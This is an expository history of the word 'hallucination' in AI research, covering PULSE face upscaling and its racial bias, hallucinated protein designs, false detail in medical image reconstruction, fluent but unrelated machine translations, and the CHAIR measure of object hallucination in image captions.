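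Duke Today's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020) said that PULSE was "imagining" eyelashes and stubble that were not there. The article also said that nobody could use the system to identify people. About a week later, the programmer Denis Malimonov's online tool, Face Depixelizer, made PULSE easy to try. On the weekend of 20 June, a Twitter user posted the tool's enlargement of a small picture of Barack Obama. Obama was still recognizable in the small picture, but the enlarged face was a white man's.

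Vice's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI’s racial bias problem* reported that pictures of the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the actor Lucy Liu also came out as white women. Robert Ness, a machine-learning engineer who ran the program himself, thought the Obama picture had such an effect because people recognized him. They already knew his face, so they had a prior that PULSE lacked. PULSE's output only had to be a realistic face that matched the pixels when shrunk, and the face of a paler man in dimmer light could also match them. The artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge that there were probably millions of matching faces, "all of them equally 'correct'".

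In the first public version of the code, PULSE returned a face even if its search found no match. It should have reported the failure. Tait had made much the same complaint about FRUMP. Menon and colleagues checked whether such failures explained the white faces PULSE returned, using 100 pictures from each of several groups. The search succeeded for 79.2 per cent of Black faces, 83.4 per cent of white faces, and 87 to just over 90 per cent of faces in the other groups. White faces had the second-lowest rate, so failed searches were probably not the main cause.

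They also tried spheres of different sizes and many random starting points, with no apparent effect, so they mainly suspected StyleGAN itself. An analysis they cite had found that 72.6 per cent of StyleGAN's faces were white, 13.8 per cent Asian, 10.1 per cent Black and 3.4 per cent Indian. With this prior, a search among matching faces will usually end at a white one.

Klingemann disagreed and blamed the search. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported that he had used the same StyleGAN model with a different search and got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama. His result shows that StyleGAN could produce such faces, but the training data could still have made them rare. Menon and colleagues note that with a loose enough search StyleGAN can reproduce a cat, and that loosening their own limits further generally gave unrealistic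 faces. The data and the search probably both contributed. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024), a case study of the later StyleGAN3, identifies the discriminator as another possible source of bias, while accepting that imbalances in the Flickr photographs probably affect the faces too.

The researchers had missed the problem because they tested PULSE on pictures from CelebA HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs in which almost 90 per cent of the faces are white. Menon, who is Indian, told The Register (*Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases*, 2020) that when they tried PULSE on his picture, "a lot of the times it would make me white". His co-author Alex Damian said a more varied test set would have revealed the problem earlier.

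Critics disagreed about what was to blame. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that such systems are biased when their data is biased, and that this matters more in a product than in an academic paper. Timnit Gebru, an expert on algorithmic bias, objected that the data alone does not explain the harm. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, called the failure to test on people of colour astounding and said that research sets the norms that engineers follow. LeCun later acknowledged that bias has several causes. The CelebA case supports Raji's point about testing, because the researchers had used the field's usual benchmark and good results on it had hidden the fault.

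Menon and colleagues added a discussion of bias to their paper and described the face version of PULSE as "purely" an art project. On the PULSE code page, they wrote that using it to identify people "is impossible" because it makes imaginary faces. In the paper, they went further and argued that PULSE shows nobody can recognize a face from a blurry picture, since many different faces shrink to the same one. This claim is too strong, because people did recognize Obama by comparing the picture with a face they knew. PULSE does show that the enlarged face is no evidence of who was in the small picture, which matches Baker and Kanade's remark that enlargement adds no information.

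The Verge wrote of "inventing new faces" and The Register of faces "dreamed up" by StyleGAN, but neither they nor Vice used "hallucination" to describe the white face generated from a picture of Obama. They called the fault "bias", while the paper still used "hallucination" to name the task.

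## Invented detail in protein design and medical scans

Protein designers and medical-imaging researchers both took "hallucination" from work on pictures, but only the protein designers meant it as praise. In 2021 a protein laboratory named a new technique after the images made by Google's DeepDream. At about the same time, a medical-imaging group cited Baker and Kanade's research on enlarging images of faces and defined hallucination as a kind of error that could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

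### Proteins from random sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, and their order determines the shape the chain folds into. By 2020, neural networks could often predict the shape from the order. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), working with David Baker at the University of Washington, ran one of these networks in reverse to find new proteins. They took the idea from DeepDream, a program that starts with a network trained to recognize something, such as faces, and alters an arbitrary picture until the network recognizes a face in it more strongly. They explain that people often call such pictures hallucinations because they show what the network treats as an ideal face, not an actual one.

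Their network, trRosetta, predicts how far apart each pair of amino acids will be in the folded protein, giving a probability for each range of distances. They started with a random sequence of 100 amino acids. Random chains almost never fold into a definite shape, and the network's predictions were correspondingly vague. At each step, the program swapped one randomly chosen amino acid for another and reran the network. It kept the change if the predictions became more definite, and occasionally if they became less definite, which helps this kind of search avoid getting stuck. After about 20,000 steps, the predictions were nearly always at least as definite as those for natural proteins.

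The measure of definiteness was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For one pair of amino acids it is

D = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is the predicted probability of a distance range and q is the background probability, which depends only on the length of the chain and the pair's separation along it. Suppose there are four ranges, each with a background probability of 0.25. If the network also predicts 0.25 for each, D is zero. If it predicts 0.97 for one range and 0.01 for each of the others, D is about 1.22. A high score rewards a definite prediction of any shape, so different random starts led to different folds. It can't show whether a real chain would fold that way.

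Anishchenko and colleagues ran the search 2,000 times and chose 129 of the resulting designs to make. They produced the proteins from synthetic genes in the bacterium *E. coli* and purified them. Twenty-seven designs gave proteins that stayed in solution as single chains or small clusters and absorbed polarized light as the predicted structures should. This light test indicates roughly how much of a protein consists of spirals and flat sheets, but not how they fit together, so the team determined three structures in detail, two by X-ray crystallography and one by nuclear magnetic resonance.

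The backbones of these three proteins typically differed from the predictions by 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart.) In the third protein, whose surface the team had modified, each half matched the prediction better on its own than the whole did. The results are good evidence that the method can work, but the evidence for the exact fold of the other 24 proteins is much weaker.

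The network's prior also introduced a fault. Many of the proteins stuck together, although they were designed as single chains. Anishchenko and colleagues think the network had learned features that natural proteins use to attach to partners, including water-repelling patches on the surface. When they replaced such patches in some of the designs, those proteins stayed separate. The researchers used "hallucination" for the entire protein, not just these unwanted patches.

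GeekWire reported that the researchers had "embraced the term", and quoted Anishchenko's description of the proteins as "just what a computer dreams up". In the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021), Baker explained that designers previously had to study related natural structures and work out a set of rules for each new type of fold, whereas the network had already captured general principles.

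Protein designers soon used the word for a particular procedure. *Scaffolding protein functional sites using deep learning*, a 2022 paper, distinguishes "constrained hallucination", which changes a sequence step by step until its predicted structure contains a desired working part, from "inpainting", which starts from the working part and fills in the rest in one pass. Both are hallucination as method in the sense used here, but only the step-by-step search kept the name. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, 21,021 of roughly 28,000 designs passed computer checks for folding, while an older method had a success rate of 0.39 per cent on a simpler problem.

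### Tumours added and removed

In medical imaging, Cohen, Luck and Honari had already used the word to describe a danger in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018). They studied programs that translate one kind of magnetic resonance image (MRI) into another. The two kinds, Flair and T1, show the same tissue with different contrast.

One of the programs, CycleGAN, learns from a collection of Flair images and a separate collection of T1 images, which need not show the same patients. Like StyleGAN, it trains against a discriminator. If none of the real T1 images contains a tumour, the discriminator can identify any output with a tumour as artificial, so training pushes the program to remove tumours. CycleGAN must also be able to translate its output back into the original, but this does not prevent the problem, because the output can encode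 the information needed to reconstruct the original without showing a tumour.

Cohen and colleagues varied the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0 to 100 per cent in eleven steps for each of three types of program. They tested the 33 trained models on 300 new image slices, 53 per cent of which had tumours. A classifier that was right 80 per cent of the time, rather than a doctor, checked the translated images for tumours. With CycleGAN, the share it labelled as having a tumour rose with the share in the training data. Models trained only on healthy T1 images removed tumours, and those trained only on images with tumours added them to healthy brains.

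The least affected type of model learned only to minimize the difference from the correct image at each pixel, which is similar to the training that Menon and colleagues blamed for blurry faces. Even this type failed to reproduce tumours when its training images contained none.

Cohen and colleagues called their main example a caricature. The images were synthetic and the training sets deliberately unbalanced, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but not how often it would cause harm in a hospital. They recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly, but did not object to using them as extra training data for other programs.

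### What the scanner cannot measure

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, defined the error mathematically. An MRI scanner collects measurements from which a program computes an image, and taking fewer measurements shortens the scan. Bhadra and colleagues divide any image into a measurable part, which the program can reliably recover from those measurements, and a null part, which it cannot. The null part has to come from the prior, meaning the program's assumptions about what such images look like.

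Suppose a scanner records only the average brightness of two pixels. The true brightnesses are 110 and 90, so it records 100. A network turns this reading into a picture with brightnesses of 150 and 70. The measurable part of any two-pixel picture is its average, repeated in both pixels, and the null part is the rest.

| | Whole picture | Measurable part | Null part |
|---|---|---|---|
| True tissue | 110, 90 | 100, 100 | +10, −10 |
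| Network's picture | 150, 70 | 110, 110 | +40, −40 |
| Difference | +40, −20 | +10, +10 | +30, −30 |

The last row contains the two "hallucination maps" of Bhadra and colleagues. In symbols, with a hat for the network's picture,

measurement map = θ̂<sub>meas</sub> − θ̂<sub>tp</sub>

null map = θ̂<sub>null</sub> − θ<sub>null</sub>, wherever θ̂<sub>null</sub> is not zero.

Here θ̂<sub>tp</sub> is the picture the measurements give without any prior, with pixels of 100 and 100. Anyone with the scanner's reading can calculate the measurement map and correct the error by subtracting 10 from each pixel. The new picture, 140 and 60, matches the reading exactly but still exaggerates the contrast between the pixels. The null map shows this, but calculating it requires the true tissue values, which a hospital does not have.

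The definition requires that θ̂<sub>null</sub> is not zero, so a program that adds nothing does not hallucinate. For example, a flat picture of 100 and 100 misses the real contrast between the pixels, but it contains no hallucination by this definition. Bhadra and colleagues also exclude false structures that come from noise or from a wrong model of the scanner, because the prior did not cause them.

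They tested their definition on simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual measurements. They trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains and compared it with two methods that used no training images. In the areas that the null maps marked as suspect, the network's images of other adults were closer to the truth, with a median similarity score of 0.84 against 0.71 and 0.73. On images from a study of children with epilepsy, its score fell to 0.75, while the other two scored 0.73 and 0.76. The children's images also came from different scanners, so age may not explain the whole drop. But the learned prior lost its advantage on unfamiliar images, as it did in Baker and Kanade's program when the input was not a face.

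Bhadra and colleagues say they wanted their definition to agree with the mathematical notion of hallucination in super-resolution, and they cite Baker and Kanade's 2002 paper. This is a documented link between the two main uses of the word. They kept the idea of detail supplied by a prior but counted only the incorrect detail as hallucination.

### False detail in recent scans

The two-pixel scanner also shows why better training cannot fully remove the problem. If 90 and 110 is as common in real tissue as 110 and 90, a program that always answers 110 and 90 will put the bright spot on the wrong side for half of these patients. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a program will transfer some small false details if its output is too insensitive to noise, or if its answers fit the measurements and are all very similar.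 They also show how to calculate a limit on the size of such details for programs whose output is realistic and fits the measurements.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a program for faster MRI, as evidence that hallucinations are common. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, but new artifacts appeared in 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences. "Artifact" covers any flaw the imaging process introduces, so the 84.8 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the program invented lesions. Some artifacts did look like possible disease, but other images of the same patients showed no lesions in those places.

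Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have published further examples. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a network to enlarge CT scans fourfold. In one result, a single loop of bowel became two. In another, fat looked like air. This could mislead a radiologist, because even a little air in an unexpected place can matter. They find such errors by comparing small patches of the output with a reference image made from complete data.

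They also tested MRI scans with a third of the usual measurements. The method flagged 43 of 196 patches in a network's output, 42 in that of a program with a handwritten prior, and 60 in a standard reconstruction with no learned prior. The network's picture had fewer suspect patches than the standard one but looked cleaner, so a reader would have less reason to doubt it. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, argue that this matters more than the number of errors. They define a hallucination as a plausible error, whether or not it affects care, and warn that a device that makes fewer harmful errors could still lead to worse outcomes if doctors don't notice them.

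Researchers still disagree about whether removing real structures counts as hallucination. Cohen and colleagues and Kc and colleagues include it. In *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026), Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues limit the word to plausible abnormalities or artifacts that AI adds. They call a missed lesion an "illusion", in line with Esquirol's distinction, and an invented organ a "delusion". By their definition, a program that erased every tumour would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a program with a low rate is not necessarily safe.

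One partial remedy is to show doctors which parts of the image depend on guesswork. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) acknowledges that hallucinations may not be fully avoidable and suggests supplying uncertainty maps with the images. For the two-pixel scanner, such a map would mark both pixels as uncertain.

### Testing a protein and reading a scan

Protein designers can test an invented protein before anyone relies on it. Anishchenko and colleagues lost some genes and laboratory time on the 102 designs that failed, but no patient had taken them. Their starting sequences were random and recorded nothing that the designs could misrepresent. A scan, by contrast, is evidence about one patient, and the doctor usually has no complete version to compare it with. Repeating the scan slowly would provide one but use up the time that the fast scan saved.

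Some medical researchers also use the word for a method, so the two uses do not correspond exactly to different scientific fields. *How Hallucinatory A.I. Helps Science Dream Up Big Breakthroughs* (The New York Times, 2024) mentions a cancer researcher, Harini Veeraraghavan, who put "Hallucinated MRI" in the title of a paper on sharpening blurry medical images.

The Times article presented hallucination as a source of discoveries. It described antibiotic research, weather forecasting and a catheter whose sawtooth-like inner walls stop bacteria from swimming towards the bladder. A team that included Anima Anandkumar of Caltech had used AI to generate thousands of catheter shapes and chosen the most effective. Anandkumar told the newspaper that such designs require testing. She disliked the word "hallucination", and the team's paper did not use it. The Times also included a surprising winning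 move by DeepMind's Go program in 2016, which broadens the term to cover almost any new idea from a machine.

The article overstated the protein result, reporting that microbes had "churned out 129 new kinds of proteins". The team tried 129 designs, and only 27 gave the well-behaved proteins described above. Baker told the Times that diffusion, a newer design method, was faster than hallucination and succeeded more often.

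In October 2024, Baker received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. The Times noted that the Nobel committee did not mention hallucinations in its detailed review of his work, while its news release praised "one imaginative protein creation after another". The newspaper took this as a sign that parts of the scientific establishment considered the word unmentionable.

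The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' review, *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), does not use the word "hallucination" in its fifteen pages or include the 2021 hallucination paper among its 47 references. It dates Baker's breakthrough to 2003, when his laboratory published Top7, a protein with a fold unknown in nature. The team had designed Top7 with Rosetta, a program that assembled fragments of known structures and calculated physical forces. The committee may have disliked the word, or it may have left out the hallucination paper because the prize was mainly for earlier work. The date alone does not explain the omission, since the review cites another 2021 paper from Baker's group, on predicting protein structures. The review gives no reason, and the Times quoted nobody from the committee about it.

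## Translations unrelated to their source, 2015–2021

Every translation has a source, so anyone who reads both languages can check whether a program has made something up. Researchers in machine translation had earlier used "hallucination" for something harmless, but by 2018 they were using it for output that was unrelated to its source.

### Words with no counterpart

Statistical translation programs of the early 2000s learned from sentences paired with their human translations. They first had to work out which words in each pair corresponded, a step called alignment. Deng and Byrne (2005), in *HMM Word and Phrase Alignment for Statistical Machine Translation*, described a model that divides the translated sentence into phrases and traces each phrase to one word of the source. Some phrases have no such word. When "I like tea" is translated into French as *J'aime le thé*, no English word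 corresponds to the article *le*. The model traces such phrases to an imaginary empty word and records them in what Deng and Byrne called a "binary hallucination sequence".

The sequence has one number, h, for each phrase:

h = 1 if a source word produced the phrase (probability 1 − p<sub>0</sub>)

h = 0 if the empty word produced it (probability p<sub>0</sub>)

For *J'*, *aime*, *le* and *thé*, the sequence is 1, 1, 0, 1. If p<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, the probability of this sequence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.07. The hallucinated word *le* is correct because French grammar requires it, and the model only has to account for its presence.

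Earlier alignment programs already had an empty word, and Deng and Byrne did not explain why they used "hallucination" for the words it produced. Deng and Byrne (2008) reused the title for a journal article, but this sense of "hallucination" goes back at least to the 2005 paper. This use is an exception to Pearson's account, in which researchers working on text use the term for a failure. It does not quite fit hallucination as method either, because human translators had added the words and the program only accounted for them.

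### A made-up web address

Zimmer named a 2015 blog post, Karpathy's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, as the origin of the term. The post described language models that write text from scratch, one character at a time, and carry forward a set of numbers summarizing what came before.

Karpathy trained one network on 96 megabytes of English Wikipedia. It produced articles with links, dates and sentences such as "Copyright was the succession of independence in the slop of Syrian influence". One passage included a Yahoo web address that ended in a long string of digits and letters, like that of a news story. Karpathy wrote that the address did not exist and that the model had hallucinated it.

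The network had learned the format of a web address, much as DeepSeek-V3 had learned the format of a birthday. The address was false in the sense that it led to no page, but it could not be unfaithful to a source, because the network had none. Karpathy wanted text that looked like Wikipedia, and the address showed how much of that style the network had learned, so he was not complaining about it.

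The post went viral, as Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, so many people who worked on language could have seen the word there. At least one linguist who wrote about hallucinations in translation had read the post.

### Strange translations in 2017

In April 2017 the linguist Mark Liberman typed a few Japanese characters into Google Translate and repeated them more and more times. His post on the group blog Language Log, *What a tangled web they weave*, lists the results for one sequence. The first outputs were "Juice" and "News", followed by nonsense syllables and then complete sentences such as "It is a good thing to see and do." Liberman called these outputs "recursively induced hallucinations". Readers tried other characters, and one reader, Zimmer, got "IMPORTANT: I can not go wrong."

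Another linguist, Geoff Pullum, urged Liberman to explain what was happening. Pullum thought that most people imagined the program making the mistakes a human translator would, such as choosing the wrong sense of a word from a dictionary. The mistakes it made with repeated characters seemed to be of a different kind. A two-character Thai sequence typed 18 times gave "This is how it is supposed to be", and the output stayed the same through 24 repetitions, then changed at the 25th.

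Liberman replied a few days later in Language Log's *Electric sheep*. He argued that recurrent networks like the one Google Translate now used, which feed their own results back into their calculations, are prone to instability. Input unlike anything in the training text was most likely to trigger it. He thought a filter for very unlikely input would stop most of the nonsense, though he expected ordinary input to produce some as well. One reader compared the program to people who make mistakes because they cannot say "I don't know", which was similar to Tait's complaint about FRUMP.

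Liberman also reprinted Karpathy's imitation of Wikipedia and called the whole passage a hallucination, whereas Karpathy had used the word for the address. The reprint is a documented link between the two, although Liberman did not say he had taken the word from Karpathy. People outside research still used the word loosely. In March 2018 a Wired headline applied it to programs that attackers had fooled with subtle changes to images, text or audio, and Language Log's *AI hallucinations* reminded readers of Google's odd translations.

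Translation researchers had meanwhile found that ordinary sentences could produce similar results. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (June 2017), Koehn and Knowles compared neural networks with the older statistical programs. They trained one system of each type on each of five kinds of German and English text, then tested every system on all five. One test sentence, *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), came from film subtitles.

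| Training text | Neural translation | Statistical translation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medicine | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

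When given unfamiliar text, most of the neural systems produced sentences like those they had been trained on. The system trained on software text produced something resembling a help page, and the one trained on the Koran produced religious advice. The statistical systems mostly did badly too, but they often left German words untranslated, so readers could tell that something had gone wrong.

Koehn and Knowles were concerned that "hallucinated content" could mislead people who use translation to get the gist of a foreign text. They chose the word themselves, but used it only once and did not define it. Koehn and Knowles worked at Johns Hopkins University, where Deng had worked earlier, but they do not cite Deng and Byrne's paper and they use the word to mean something different.

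Too little training text had a similar effect. Koehn and Knowles trained an English–Spanish network on about 400,000 words, roughly a thousandth of their training text, and had it translate "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". The Spanish output means "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". Koehn and Knowles considered the output respectable when the network was trained on a sixty-fourth of the text or more, although at a sixty-fourth it still translated "Republican" as "Syrian". When trained on all the text, the network translated better than a statistical system trained on the same sentence pairs.

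Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) found the same contrast as Koehn and Knowles in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*. On unfamiliar kinds of text, statistical systems mostly kept the meaning but produced poor sentences, while neural systems produced good sentences with the wrong meaning. They defined hallucinations as translations that are "fluent but unrelated to the source". "Sughum gravecorn" would not be a hallucination by this definition because it is not fluent.

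### One extra word

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues at Google gave the term a testable definition. They used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material" and showed how to produce them deliberately. Other researchers usually list Katherine Lee first and cite the paper as Lee and colleagues.

Sources also disagree on the date of the Google paper. Google's page lists it as due to appear at a 2018 conference on machine learning. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) places it at a workshop of a different conference that year, and some other papers give 2019. All these dates are later than the Language Log posts and Koehn and Knowles' paper, although the Google group presented the term as its own.

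*Hallucination*, a summary on the website Anwarvic, describes the test. The researchers had a network translate German sentences into English and scored each result against a human translation. They discarded sentences that scored 0.09 or less, because the network could not translate those properly. Then they inserted one item, such as a common word, a rare word or a punctuation mark, at the beginning of the German sentence, somewhere in the middle, or at or near the end. They counted a hallucination if the new translation scored 0.01 or less against the first one, which meant the two had almost nothing in common.

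The score is a version of BLEU, a standard measure that counts the words and short runs of words that two translations share. Leaving aside a penalty for translations that are too short, the Google version is

score = (share of single words in common) × (share of neighbouring word pairs in common)<sup>0.8</sup>.

For example, Raunak and colleagues used the German sentence *das ist eine unerfreuliche situation, die wir künftig vermeiden wollen* in their experiments. One of their networks translated it as "this is an unpleasant situation that we're trying to avoid in the future". The human translation is "that is an undesirable situation, we do not want that situation in the future". If "we're" counts as two words, 8 of the network's 14 words and 3 of its 13 word pairs also occur in the human translation. The score is (8/14) × (3/13)<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 0.18, which passes the first threshold.

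Now suppose an extra word at the beginning of the input changes the output to "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". This shares three words with the first translation ("the", "that" and "this") but no word pairs, so the score is zero and the test counts the output as a hallucination.

According to Anwarvic's summary, the researchers could cause hallucinations in 73 per cent of the sentences in a standard test set when the network chose the most probable next word at every step. The figure fell to 48 per cent with beam search, in which the network keeps several partial translations and chooses among them later. A sentence counted towards these figures if at least one of the hundreds of items the researchers could insert caused a hallucination, so someone who typed an ordinary German sentence would have met one much less often.

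Later researchers changed the test. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applied it with thresholds of 20 and 3 on the usual 0-to-100 BLEU scale, and disturbed the beginning of the translation instead of the source. Hallucination rates from different versions of the test are therefore hard to compare.

The Google group also looked for causes inside the network. For each word it produces, a translation network of this kind spreads a fixed amount of weight, called attention, over the words of the source. In a good translation, the weight usually moves through the source as the output grows. Agarwal and colleagues reported that hallucinations could be recognized from the attention weights and from the stability of the decoder, the part of the network that produces the translation. The 2022 study measured how much the source contributed to each output word and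 found that its network made little use of the source during hallucinations.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding a disturbed copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set, worked best, but mainly against the kinds of insertion used in training. The group also tried making the network less dependent on individual connections and linking the start of the decoder to the end of the encoder, which reads the source.

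The researchers built a network that could not behave chaotically, and it hallucinated significantly more than the original. This counts against a simple version of Liberman's explanation, that chaotic behaviour in the recurrent network caused the hallucinations, though the new network may have differed in other ways that mattered. They also tested a small version of the Transformer, a design that has no recurrence and that later language models relied on. Insertions made it hallucinate about 15 per cent of the time on average, so recurrence cannot be the only cause.

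### Detached and repetitive output

Raunak and colleagues at Microsoft kept the Google test for what they called hallucinations under perturbation, which occur when the source sentence is altered. They added "natural" hallucinations, in which an unaltered sentence gets a severely inadequate translation, and divided these into two kinds. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. In one example, a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls became a speech that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination repeats the same sequence of words. In one example, a sentence about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas became a repeated phrase about where the United States "has been".

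The sentence about the unpleasant situation shows how these definitions differ. If a network produces the output about the football player only after someone inserts a word, that output counts as a hallucination under the Google test. If the network produces it without an insertion, the sentence is excluded from the test as badly translated, but by Raunak and colleagues' definition the output is a natural hallucination of the detached kind. If an insertion makes the network return the German unchanged, that also counts as a hallucination under the Google test, even though the output is still in German. Raunak and colleagues excluded copied and shortened output from their natural category.

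None of these definitions is likely to cover a network that writes "pleasant" for "unpleasant" and gets everything else right. The sentence would share nearly all its words with a correct translation, and a human judge might not call it severely inadequate. Koehn and Knowles had found a real error of this sort. Their neural system translated a German clause about the police closing in on a man as "police stabbed him", while the statistical system left the difficult verb in German. An English reader would have no reason to doubt the stabbing, whereas the football player at least looks out of place in a text about something else. (The later division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations suits small errors better than output that is wrong from beginning to end.)

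### Memorized sentences

Raunak and colleagues suspected that a network is most easily upset by sentences it has memorized, meaning those it translates well only because it saw them in training. To find them, they trained ten Transformers on different random selections of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a German–English collection of 160,000. For each pair they calculated

memorization value = average score of networks trained with the pair − average score of networks trained without it.

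The score measures how closely a network's output matches the human translation in the collection. An ordinary sentence about people having the same brain had a value of 0, because the networks did equally well when trained without it. A line in which someone says *mjam* five times, which the human translator rendered as "gobble", had a value of 0.94, because a network could not learn that translation from anything else in the collection.

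They took the 100 pairs with the highest memorization values and 100 random pairs from the rest, and put each of 30 common words in front of every source sentence. At least one word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences but in only 1 of the random ones. These counts are for memorization measured with a score based on shared runs of characters. They were 42 and 2 with BLEU, and 8 and 4 with a score that accepted only exact matches, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how memorization is measured.

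The networks' attention was also concentrated on fewer source words for memorized sentences than for random ones. The last item in the source received an average of 35 per cent of the attention for memorized sentences and 25 per cent for random ones. Other researchers had already seen poor attention patterns in hallucinated translations.

The experiment gives good evidence that memorized sentences are fragile, but memorization may not be the only reason. Many of the memorized examples are odd, such as lists of sums or a repeated shout of "move", and an extra word may disrupt such sentences more. Raunak and colleagues noticed this difference but left measuring it to later work. They also tested sentences from the training set, while the Google group used a standard test set, which researchers normally keep out of training. Memorization of individual sentences therefore cannot directly explain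 the 73 per cent.

### Bad pairs in the training text

To study natural hallucinations, Raunak and colleagues examined the training text. Programs collect much of this text by searching the web for pages that seem to be translations of each other, and some of the pairs are wrong. Even their own collection contained a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" paired with "it looks like the technological problem is solved".

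They added 21,000 wrong pairs, about 12 per cent of the total, in four patterns, and trained a separate network on each. They then checked by hand how each network translated 21 German sentences, including the one about the unpleasant situation.

| Wrong pairs added | Output for the example sentence | Hallucinations in 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | "this is an unpleasant situation …" | 0 |
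| 21,000 different sources, each with a different translation | "the us, in particular, is not alone" | 7 |
| 21 translations, each attached to 1,000 different sources | "the football player said …" | 9 |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different translations | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades …" | 16 repetitive |
| 21 sources, each with one translation, repeated 1,000 times | "that is what she said" | Not counted |

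The type of bad data affected the type of hallucination. When the same wrong translation was paired with many source sentences, the network tended to reuse it for sentences outside its training data, and eight of its nine hallucinations were exact copies from the training text. When one source sentence had a thousand conflicting translations, the network had no consistent answer to learn and often produced repetitive text.

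Raunak and colleagues did not report a hallucination rate for the last network because the figure would have been uninformative. The network had learned the wrong translations perfectly and reproduced them when prompted. "That is what she said" is as unfaithful to the German as the translation about the football player, but the fault lies entirely in the data people used to train the network.

The effect was weaker from English into German, where the repeated translations caused only 2 hallucinations in the 21 sentences and the conflicting translations caused 10 repetitive ones. With so few sentences, the exact rates mean little, but the network with no added errors produced no hallucinations in either direction.

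The bad pairs hardly changed the BLEU score, the usual measure of quality. On an ordinary German-to-English test set, the network without added errors scored 33.65. The one that fell into loops on 16 of the 21 sentences scored 34.03, the highest of the five, so an engineer choosing by BLEU alone would have picked it. Most of the test sentences had nothing to do with the 21 corrupted sources, so the problem did not show up in the score.

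Such errors can also spread, because engineers often train new translation systems on the output of old ones. Raunak and colleagues built a detector that looked mainly for recurring translations that matched their sources poorly. It flagged 41 pairs in the original collection, 120 when a network trained on that collection retranslated the same German sentences, and 688 when the network trained on the repeated wrong translations did so.

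Raunak and colleagues also had the corrupted networks translate a million English sentences into German, a common way to create extra training text. The detector flagged 7,280 translations from the network with repeated wrong translations but only 3 from the one prone to loops. The detector missed most repetitive output, so the low second count is not reassuring. They recommended filtering bad pairs out of the training text but did not test how much harm training on the flagged translations would do.

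## Unsupported content in captions and summaries, 2018–2022

The translation researchers' tests detected output that was almost unrelated to its source. Errors in captions and summaries are usually smaller. A caption may describe a photograph correctly except for one object, and a summary may be correct except for a date. To study such errors, researchers needed ways to count them in otherwise correct sentences.

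### Objects that are not in the picture

One early count of hallucinations came from object detection, in which a program draws boxes around things in photographs. In *Visual Semantic Role Labeling*, Gupta and Malik (2015) tested programs that look for people doing something, such as hitting a ball, and then for the object involved. They sorted the programs' false detections into eight types and used the name "obj hallucination" for cases where the program had placed the object on a piece of background. Many of the errors for cutting and hitting were of this type. The better program had learned where an object usually lies relative to the person. It attached the highest-scoring candidate to each person it found, so it could choose a poor candidate when there was no better one. Gupta and Malik may not have been the first to use the word this way, since Ji and colleagues cite a 2009 object-detection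 paper for a similar use.

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted absent objects in sentences instead of boxes. Their measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), has two forms:

CHAIR<sub>i</sub> = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR<sub>s</sub> = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

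"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" opens with a photograph of a woman on the phone. The captioning program Neural Baby Talk described it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. One of the three objects in the caption (counting the woman) is absent, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, the share of mentioned objects that are absent, is 0.33. CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, the share of captions that mention an absent object, is 1. Another program, TopDown, wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0 on both. For the two captions together, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/5 and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1/2.

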